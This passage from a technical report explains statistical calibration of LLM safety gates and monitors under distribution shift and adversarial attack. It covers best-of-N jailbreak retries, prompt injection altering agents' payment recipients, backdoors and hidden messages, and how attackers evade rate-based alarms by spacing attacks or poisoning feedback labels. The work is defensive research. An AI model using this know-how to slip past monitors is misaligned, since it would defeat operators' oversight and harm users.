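The general test flagged almost half of the unharmed cases because many score changes don't move benign prompts across the threshold. Comparing the two models' activations directly was no more reliable. For the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, a standard similarity measure stayed at or above 0.99 (out of 1) at every layer, yet the false alarm rate tripled.

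The repair that worked was to score the stored benign prompts with the new model and set a new threshold from those scores. In all nine comparisons of the first group, this brought the false alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. However, the new threshold doesn't restore detection. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

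Other repairs were less reliable:

- **Keeping the threshold's rank in live traffic.** The false alarm rate came out at 0.98 to 1.09 times its target while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, the rate fell to less than a third of its target and the probe caught only 21 to 32% of harmful prompts.
- **Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones.** This preserved AUROC, which had hardly moved anyway. With one way of fitting the map, the false alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test, and with another in about half.
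- **Rescaling the probe's inputs to match live traffic.** This gave false alarm rates of 5 to 24 times the target, because the probe's original scale came from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts.

Shire and Kim's new threshold has no formal guarantee, but an operator can add one with the binomial calculation used earlier for false alarms. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the threshold moves from about the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest. The stored prompts still have to resemble current traffic. The operator also has to keep the prompts, not just their scores, because the old scores don't apply to the new model.

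### Reweighting the calibration cases

When the mix of requests has changed but scores and errors for a given request have not, the company can give more weight to the kinds of request that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that the rank argument still works if each calibration case has weight $w(x)$, the ratio defined above. The same weights work in conformal risk control. The company picks the highest threshold $t$ for which

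$$\frac{\sum_i w(X_i)L_i(t)+w(X_{\text{new}})}{\sum_i w(X_i)+w(X_{\text{new}})}\le\alpha .$$

Suppose leave questions were 100 of the 1,000 calibration requests and now make up 30% of traffic. Each leave question has a weight of 3, and each of the other 900 requests has a weight of 7/9. If 15 of the 49 wrong releases at the old threshold were about leave, the weighted rate for a new leave question is 7.4%, so the company needs a stricter threshold.

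Weighting has a price in data. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases,

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which here is 692 instead of 1,000. In their experiment on the noise of aircraft wings, intervals meant to be right 90% of the time were right only 82.2% of the time after a shift in the inputs. With the true weights, accuracy returned to 90.8%, but it varied more from trial to trial.

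Real operators don't know the true weights. The company could train a classifier to tell calibration requests from recent ones. If the classifier gives a request probability $g$ of being recent, the request's weight is proportional to $g/(1-g)$. This is hard to do well for text, which can vary in many ways. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method that never estimates the ratio. It also describes "doubly robust" methods, whose error is at most the product of the error in estimating the ratio and the error in modeling the scores. It is therefore enough for either error to be small. None of these methods helps with a kind of request that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight.

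If the share of wrong drafts has changed instead, but correct and wrong drafts each score as before, the weights depend on the label. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this case, called label shift, in the same way. The company must first estimate the new share of wrong drafts, $\pi$, which it can do without labels. Its original gate withheld 5% of correct drafts and 60% of wrong ones, so the share it withholds is $0.05(1-\pi)+0.60\pi$. That gives 11.6% when $\pi$ is 12%. If the gate starts to withhold 18.2%, $\pi$ must be 24%, so each wrong calibration draft gets a weight of 2 and each correct one about 0.86. This estimate is wrong if the gate is withholding more for another reason, such as a score shift.

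For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues use weights that depend only on a case's age and must be fixed in advance, such as $\rho^{j}$ for a case that is $j$ requests old. Suppose the distribution drifts by 0.01 percentage points of total variation per request. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, their bound for independent data allows the error rate to rise by up to 10 points. With $\rho=0.99$ it allows a rise of only 2 points, but the total weight of the calibration cases falls from 1,000 to 99. If the distribution hasn't drifted, the original guarantee still holds with these weights, whereas poorly estimated ratio weights can make a valid threshold invalid.

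On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of Barber and colleagues' weighted intervals stayed close to it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the weighted method from interval coverage to other losses, such as wrongly released outputs.

### Group thresholds and unfamiliar requests

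The separate topic thresholds described earlier avoid estimating weights. If selective risk is at most 5% within every topic, it is at most 5% for any mix of those topics, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the topic rates. This assumes that cases within each topic remain exchangeable. The assumption fails if the mix of cases within a topic changes, for example if leave questions start to come mainly from part-time staff, and it fails for every topic after a score shift.

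To handle requests that belong to no known topic, *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that rejects unfamiliar requests before the model answers. A linear probe on one of the model's layers learns to separate familiar inputs from a sample of unfamiliar ones, and $M$ familiar inputs are then used to set the threshold. The gate rejects a new familiar input with probability at most $\varepsilon+1/(M+1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen limit. These rejections add to the main gate's false alarms, so with 5% limits on both gates, the system could refuse about 10% of acceptable requests.

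The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs that pass the gate, and the number that pass depends heavily on how much they differ from familiar inputs. Li and colleagues compared the linear gate with several others, including one that measures an input's statistical distance from familiar inputs.

| Familiar inputs | Test inputs | Rejected by the linear gate | Rejected by the distance gate |
|---|---|---|---|
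| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation dataset | 100% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning task | 40% | 0% |
| 38 types of banking request | 39 other types of banking request | 4% | 18% |
| 38 types of banking request | Paraphrases of those same types | 13% | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% |

On the neighbouring types of banking request, the linear gate rejected no more than it did among ordinary film reviews. The distance gate rejected a few more, but it also rejected every paraphrase of a request the service was meant to handle. The false rejection guarantee doesn't prevent this because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they are not exchangeable with the calibration inputs. For the policy assistant, such a gate would probably stop a request for medical advice but let through a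 question about contractors' leave, which closely resembles a familiar question but may have a different answer.

### Paying for repeated recalibration

The most general repair is to calibrate again after every change, but each new certificate has its own chance of being wrong. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, calculate that if an operator issues 100 independent certificates with a 5% chance of error each, the probability that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. They therefore charge every attempt, including those the operator discards, to a single error budget for the whole deployment. If the operator can name a maximum number of attempts $R$, each gets $\delta/R$. Otherwise attempt number $r$ gets

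$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2},$$

and these shares add up to $\delta$ however many attempts there are.

The amount of extra data needed is modest because the required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta_r$. The table gives the minimum number of acceptable cases for a 5% false alarm limit when the total budget is also 5%.

| Attempt | Share of the error budget | Minimum acceptable cases |
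|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 59 |
| Each of ten planned attempts | 0.5% | 104 |
| First of an unlimited series | 3.0% | 69 |
| Tenth of an unlimited series | 0.03% | 158 |
| Hundredth of an unlimited series | 0.0003% | 248 |

The operator must either choose the new model, monitor and settings before drawing the fresh calibration cases, or certify every candidate on the same cases and split that attempt's share of the error budget among them. Dubey and Huo also run an alarm across all the versions to detect rising error. The chance that it ever gives a false alarm is at most its own error budget plus the budget for certificates.

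One experiment replaced a model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 0.5 billion in a question-answering system that returns a set of possible answers and should leave out the right one at most 10% of the time. The miss rate was 8.9% when the new model was calibrated on fresh data and 15.4% when it was calibrated using the old model's scores.

Each certificate assumes that the scores keep the same distribution until the next recalibration. It also assumes fresh cases, but Shire and Kim's reuse of stored prompts is still safe if those prompts played no part in choosing the update, as when a developer replaces a model on its own schedule. If the company had compared three candidate models on the stored prompts and picked the one with the fewest false alarms, it would need new prompts to set the threshold.

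## When an adversary chooses the prompts

If the company's traffic changes on its own, the company can detect the change and recalibrate. But an attacker picks prompts because the gate fails on them, and can switch to new ones after every repair. If the policy assistant can read payroll records, for example, and an employee wants to use it to learn what colleagues earn, the error that matters is a missed detection.

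### Average and worst-case prompts

Suppose one request in a thousand always defeats the gate and the others never do. The average failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that request can send it every time. This change in the mix of requests makes it 1,000 times as common and raises the failure rate to 100%. More calibration data cannot rule this out, because no useful guarantee can hold for every prompt without assumptions about the data.

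An attacker may also shift the scores on purpose. Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that misleading context cut the coverage of a conformal guarantee from 90% to 74%.

### Repeated attempts

A prompt that usually fails may still work if the attacker sends it again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $\theta$ = 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 88%, by the same formula as for repeated false alarms.

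Testing a gate against thousands of attempts per request is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from fewer. They assume that $\theta$ varies across harmful requests according to a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The share of requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is then

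$$1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)}\;\approx\;1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table uses $a=0.4$ and $b=4$, values from one of their simulations.

| Attempts per request | Requests that succeed at least once | The same, if all requests were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
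| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

Success rises more slowly when requests differ, as it did when models retried problems of mixed difficulty.

The most accurate version of the method measures the success rate at $n$ attempts, then multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by $(n/N)^a$ to predict the share unbroken after $N$ attempts. In the table, 26% are unbroken after 100 attempts, and $26\%\times 0.1^{0.4}$ gives about 10% after 1,000. In tests on real models, predictions from 100 attempts per request missed the success rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. A single-attempt test can also rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth.

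Each forecast applies only to the attack method, model and judge that produced the data. It also assumes independent attempts, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than predicted.

The operator can respond by limiting attempts. If every failed attempt triggers the monitor and the operator suspends an account at the first alarm, the prompt that works 10% of the time succeeds with probability 10% instead of 88%. Suspending at the third alarm raises that to 27%. These rules also suspend innocent users. At the 5% false alarm rate used earlier, twenty harmless requests lead to suspension 64% of the time under the first rule and 7.5% under the second, if alarms are independent. On a public service, attackers can also get around the limit by opening new accounts.

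### Calibrating on attacks

The operator can bound missed detections by calibrating on examples of attacks. The rank argument then applies to new attacks, provided they are exchangeable with those in the sample.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fields of an AI agent's tool calls, such as the amount and the recipient's account in a payment, into roles. These roles include target (where something goes), credential, command and content, and each has its own threshold and error budget. Some errors are worse than others. Text hidden in an email might change the recipient's account, which is far more serious than changing the wording of a message. A field counts as an error if untrusted text changed it against the user's wishes and the gate allowed it.

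A gate can meet a single overall error budget while failing often in a rare role, just as it can with a rare topic. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a gate could meet a 1% overall budget with errors in about 8% of them. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a gate with a 10% overall budget had an error rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

Conformal risk control with a separate 1% budget for target fields kept their error rate between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models. That test scored each field by comparing it with the attacker's own text, which no operator would have. A usable score, which compares the field with the untrusted input and the user's request, also kept the rate at or below 0.3%, with a 2% budget. The next table shows the drawbacks of the protection with the usable score.

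| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One budget for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| A budget for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

These completion rates assume that the system rejects any flagged call. If it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, the gate with separate budgets would have completed 25.2% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues estimated these rates from recorded runs, so they leave out anything an agent might have done after a rejection.

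Between 85% and 94% of target fields in the benchmarks were under attack. Where attacks are rare, even a gate that allows everything can meet an error budget calculated over all fields. Calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this problem because it bounds missed detections directly.

There may be too few attack examples to support a guarantee. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 credential fields across all six models, but a 1% error limit with 95% confidence requires 299. They therefore combined credentials with targets and commands, and the guarantee covers only the combined group.

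The bound does not cover new kinds of attack, though the gate may still stop them. With thresholds fixed in advance, the role-based gate met a 2% budget in all eight tests with different models or attacks. It also had no errors on target fields when the attacker chose the least detectable of several successful prompts from unfamiliar attack families. Fixed role thresholds without conformal calibration did equally well in the eight tests, so the gate's success there is due to the separation by role, not the calibration.

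Another test used attacks that the text comparison could not detect, and the score's AUROC fell to 0.39, worse than chance. Recalibrating on labelled examples of these attacks cut the error rate to 0.04%, but the gate then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. Calibration can restore the bound against a new attack once the operator has labelled examples of it, but the agent may no longer be worth using.

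### Recognising a new kind of attack

An operator whose gate covers only known attacks would like to know when a new one arrives. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether any known attack method could have produced a stream of prompts. Their detector, Persist-3, works from the model's activations:

1. For each known method, compare the new prompt with calibration prompts from that method, and compute the share that are at least as unusual. This is a conformal p-value, and a small one is evidence against that method.
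2. Average the negative logarithm of the p-value over the last ten prompts, separately for each method.
3. Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the method that fits best.
4. Raise an alarm if that value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Taking the lowest average prevents an alarm when the attacker switches from one known method to another, except sometimes just after the switch, when the last ten prompts include both methods.

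Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and treated the others as known. Persist-3 detected the held-out method in 45.8% of streams. A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. Held-out methods that resembled a known one were much harder to detect.

They also added the detectors to two existing guardrails and assumed that every prompt after an alarm would go to a stricter check that stops the attack. The share of successful attacks that the combined system blocked rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, from 39.7% to as much as 49.7% for one guardrail and from 30.4% to as much as 40.0% for the other.

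Persist-3's decision still depends on older prompts until it has seen twelve from the new attack method. An attacker whose prompt works 10% of the time has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve tries. The test does not guarantee a chosen false alarm rate, because its false alarm bound applies only at one fixed time and its threshold comes from validation data. The operator also has to limit the test to traffic that already looks like an attack, because ordinary questions would differ from every known attack as well.

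### PQ learning

A stronger guarantee covers test inputs of any kind, including ones unlike anything in the training data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved it in *Beyond Perturbations* for classifiers that may abstain. They call the setting PQ learning, after the distributions $P$ of the training inputs and $Q$ of the test inputs.

Suppose an agent may pay invoices up to some limit, and a monitor must learn the limit from examples. The labelled data contain permitted payments up to $400, forbidden ones from $600, and nothing in between. The monitor sets its limit at $500, but the true limit is $420. An attacker who notices the error can send 1,000 invoices for $450, and the monitor will allow them all. An abstention rule fixed before these invoices arrive may not help, because an attacker who finds one mistake that the rule doesn't catch can repeat it.

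Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks at the new inputs first:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Collect a batch of new inputs, without labels.
3. Search for another rule of the same type that agrees with the classifier on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
4. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until the search finds no such rule.

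In this example, a limit of $400 fits every labelled payment but gives a different result from the monitor on all 1,000 new ones. The system therefore abstains on payments between $400 and $500. This affects few ordinary requests, because almost no training payments fell in that range.

The true rule also agrees with the classifier on the training inputs. If the classifier were still wrong on many of the remaining new inputs, the true rule would itself be the kind of rule the search looks for, and the algorithm would not have stopped. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result satisfies

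$$P_P(\text{abstain})+P_Q(\text{answer and be wrong})\le\varepsilon .$$

The first term is the abstention rate on ordinary inputs, and the second is the released-and-wrong rate on the test inputs. No method can usefully limit abstention on the test inputs, because the right response to a batch made up entirely of attacks may be to reject all of it. A similar guarantee holds when the attacker knows the training data, the classifier and the true rule before choosing the batch.

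The guarantee requires the algorithm to see the unlabelled inputs before it decides where to abstain, so it suits a daily review better than a gate that must answer immediately. The algorithm could avoid the wait by abstaining on any input where two rules that fit the training data disagree, but it might then abstain on everything.

The true rule must also be one the classifier could learn, and it must stay the same between training and test. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that learning from adversarial inputs is meaningless without some relation between training and test labels. If the best available rule is wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases, no method can guarantee a rate of errors and abstentions below roughly $\sqrt\eta$. With $\eta$ = 1%, that is about 10%, ignoring constants.

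The third drawback is the amount of data needed. The achievable $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to constants and logarithms, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. A linear probe on 4,000 activations has $d$ = 4,001, so reaching 5% would take about 1.6 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this square-root rate in this setting.

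Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the square root by giving each abstention a cost $c$, where an error costs 1. Their method chooses abstentions to minimise the worst loss under any rule that fits the training data. If an attacker replaces a share $q$ of the test inputs, the average loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

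$$c\,q+\frac{2d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $c$ = 0.1, $q$ = 5%, $d$ = 10, $n$ = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.5% + 2.9% = 3.4%. The attacker's share adds little because abstaining carries a small penalty. This method also needs the test inputs in advance and assumes that the true rule belongs to the class.

Later work has changed what the system can reject. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) compares PQ learning with a cruder approach that accepts or rejects a whole test set. If a public service used the cruder approach, one attacker's prompts could block everyone else's.

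### Consensus sampling

PQ learning applies to classifiers. For generated text, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir combine several models without knowing which are safe (*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, November 2025). They mainly address harm that inspection cannot find, such as a secret message in an image or a deliberate flaw in a long program. Such an output is usually much more probable under the model that produced it than under the others.

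The operator chooses $k$ models, the number $s$ of them to treat as safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. For each prompt:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that exact answer.
3. Release the answer with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$.
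4. Otherwise start another round, and abstain after $R$ rounds.

The table shows the third step for three models, with $s$ = 2.

| Candidate answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.015 / 0.020 = 75% |
| Program with a flaw planted by model C | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0001 / 0.0667 = 0.15% |

The proof starts with a single round. The probability of drawing an answer $y$ is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of release cancels that average, so the round releases $y$ with probability

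$$g(y)=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y),$$

where $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$ are the models' probabilities in increasing order.

Let $U$ be any set of unsafe answers and $S$ the $s$ models least likely to produce one. For each answer, the $s$ smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from the models in $S$. Summing over $U$ shows that one round releases an unsafe answer with probability at most $\bar r$, the average risk of the models in $S$. Over $R$ rounds the probabilities add up to at most

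$$P(\text{unsafe release})\le R\,\bar r .$$

The operator doesn't have to list the unsafe answers or know which models are safe. The bound also holds separately for every prompt. It avoids the earlier impossibility result because it compares the system's risk with that of the safest models on the same prompt, and does not guarantee that this risk is low.

The system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, where the overlap $Z=\sum_y g(y)$ is the probability that a round releases anything. With $R$ = 10, an average risk of 0.0001 and $Z$ = 0.3, the risk is at most 0.001 and the system abstains on $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of attempts.

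If the operator knows $Z$, the formula for retries gives a tighter limit,

$$\frac{\bar r}{Z}\left(1-(1-Z)^R\right),$$

which is about 0.0003 here. Even with unlimited rounds, the risk cannot exceed $\bar r/Z$. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a smaller multiple of the safest models' average risk, whichever $s$ models are the safe ones.

One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the source that hid the numbers gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to almost everything else.

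### Shared weaknesses and low overlap

The bound is useful only if at least $s$ models are safe on the attacker's prompt, and some jailbreaks work on many models. If a prompt makes every model give a harmful answer half the time, $\bar r$ is 0.5 and the bound with ten rounds is 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ of the models to defeat the method.

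Models also share ordinary mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered the same questions. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, but only 76.9% on the science questions in GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. These figures measure correctness, not safety, but they show that agreement among separate models can be weak evidence.

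Low overlap also limits the method. Two harmless models may phrase a long answer so differently that neither assigns much probability to the other's exact words. If $Z$ were 0.001 instead of 0.3, ten rounds would end in abstention 99% of the time. Reducing abstention to 2.8% again would take about 3,565 rounds, which would raise the general risk bound from 0.1% to 36%. Even the tighter bound would be about 10%. Overlap is much higher for short, constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, so the method works better for an agent's choice of recipient than for a long report.

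The risk also accumulates over repeated requests. If it is at most 0.001 per request and the runs are independent, an attacker who sends the same prompt 1,000 times has up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the operator still needs to limit attempts.

Agreement can also serve as a filter during training. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate model on each data source, combine the models' predictions one token at a time, and train a new model on the resulting answers. This way, the models don't need to agree on a whole answer. In their tests, the method reduced unsafe medical advice learned from one source while keeping the skill that the sources shared. It relies on more sources teaching the wanted behaviour than teaching any one unwanted behaviour, and the new model has no bound like $R\,\bar r$.

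### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all $R$ rounds fail, it takes the rejected answers that had the highest chance of release and returns the one whose $k-s$ highest model probabilities have the largest sum.

This adds a term to the bound. If $\rho$ is the probability that the final step returns an unsafe answer,

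$$P(\text{unsafe release})\le R\,\bar r+(1-Z)^R\rho .$$

In the worked example, the second term can reach 2.8 percentage points, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 2.9%. Increasing $R$ shrinks the second term but increases the first.

The experiments simulated groups of models in which an adversary controlled some members. The main measure was the share of requests answered by a safe model, so abstentions counted as failures. The share answered by an unsafe model is 100% minus this share and the share of abstentions.

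| Average over three kinds of test | Original method | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by a safe model | 12.6% | 77.4% |
| Abstained | 75.8% | 0% |
| Answered by an unsafe model | 11.7% | 22.6% |

The variant is far more useful than the original method to someone who needs an answer, but it returned an unsafe model's answer about twice as often. Such answers are not always harmful, so the figures in the last row are not rates of harm. When a gate is meant to stop misuse, the original method's abstentions help prevent it.

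### What anytime-valid tests still do

The e-processes used to monitor deployment remain valid when an attacker adapts, because Ville's inequality doesn't require requests to be independent or exchangeable. If an attacker pushes the chance of harm on any request above the stated limit, an alarm is correct.

These tests cannot prevent the first harmful release, because the evidence rises only after a release is labeled harmful. Suppose the company sets a limit of one harmful release per 1,000 and tunes the test to detect a rate of 1%. Each harmful release multiplies the evidence by 10, and each harmless one by 0.991. Two harmful releases close together at the start bring the evidence to nearly 100, past the alarm level of 20.

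An attacker can avoid the alarm by spreading attacks out. One successful attack followed by 999 harmless requests multiplies the evidence by about 0.001. After 10,000 requests the attacker has ten harmful answers, but the rate is exactly at the limit of one in 1,000, so the test has correctly raised no alarm. For serious misuse, the company should count harmful releases per user or treat each one as an incident, since an attacker can lower any rate measured over all requests by adding harmless ones.

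The labels also have to be right. Thresholds learned from users' feedback are unsafe if the attacker is one of those users and marks harmful answers as good. If staff instead check a random 1% of releases, on average a hundred harmful answers will have been released by the time they see one. When even one failure is unacceptable, the gate has to limit the possible actions beforehand, for example with a setwise sound list of permitted recipients. The list's risk bound holds even if the attacker controls the model that chooses from it.
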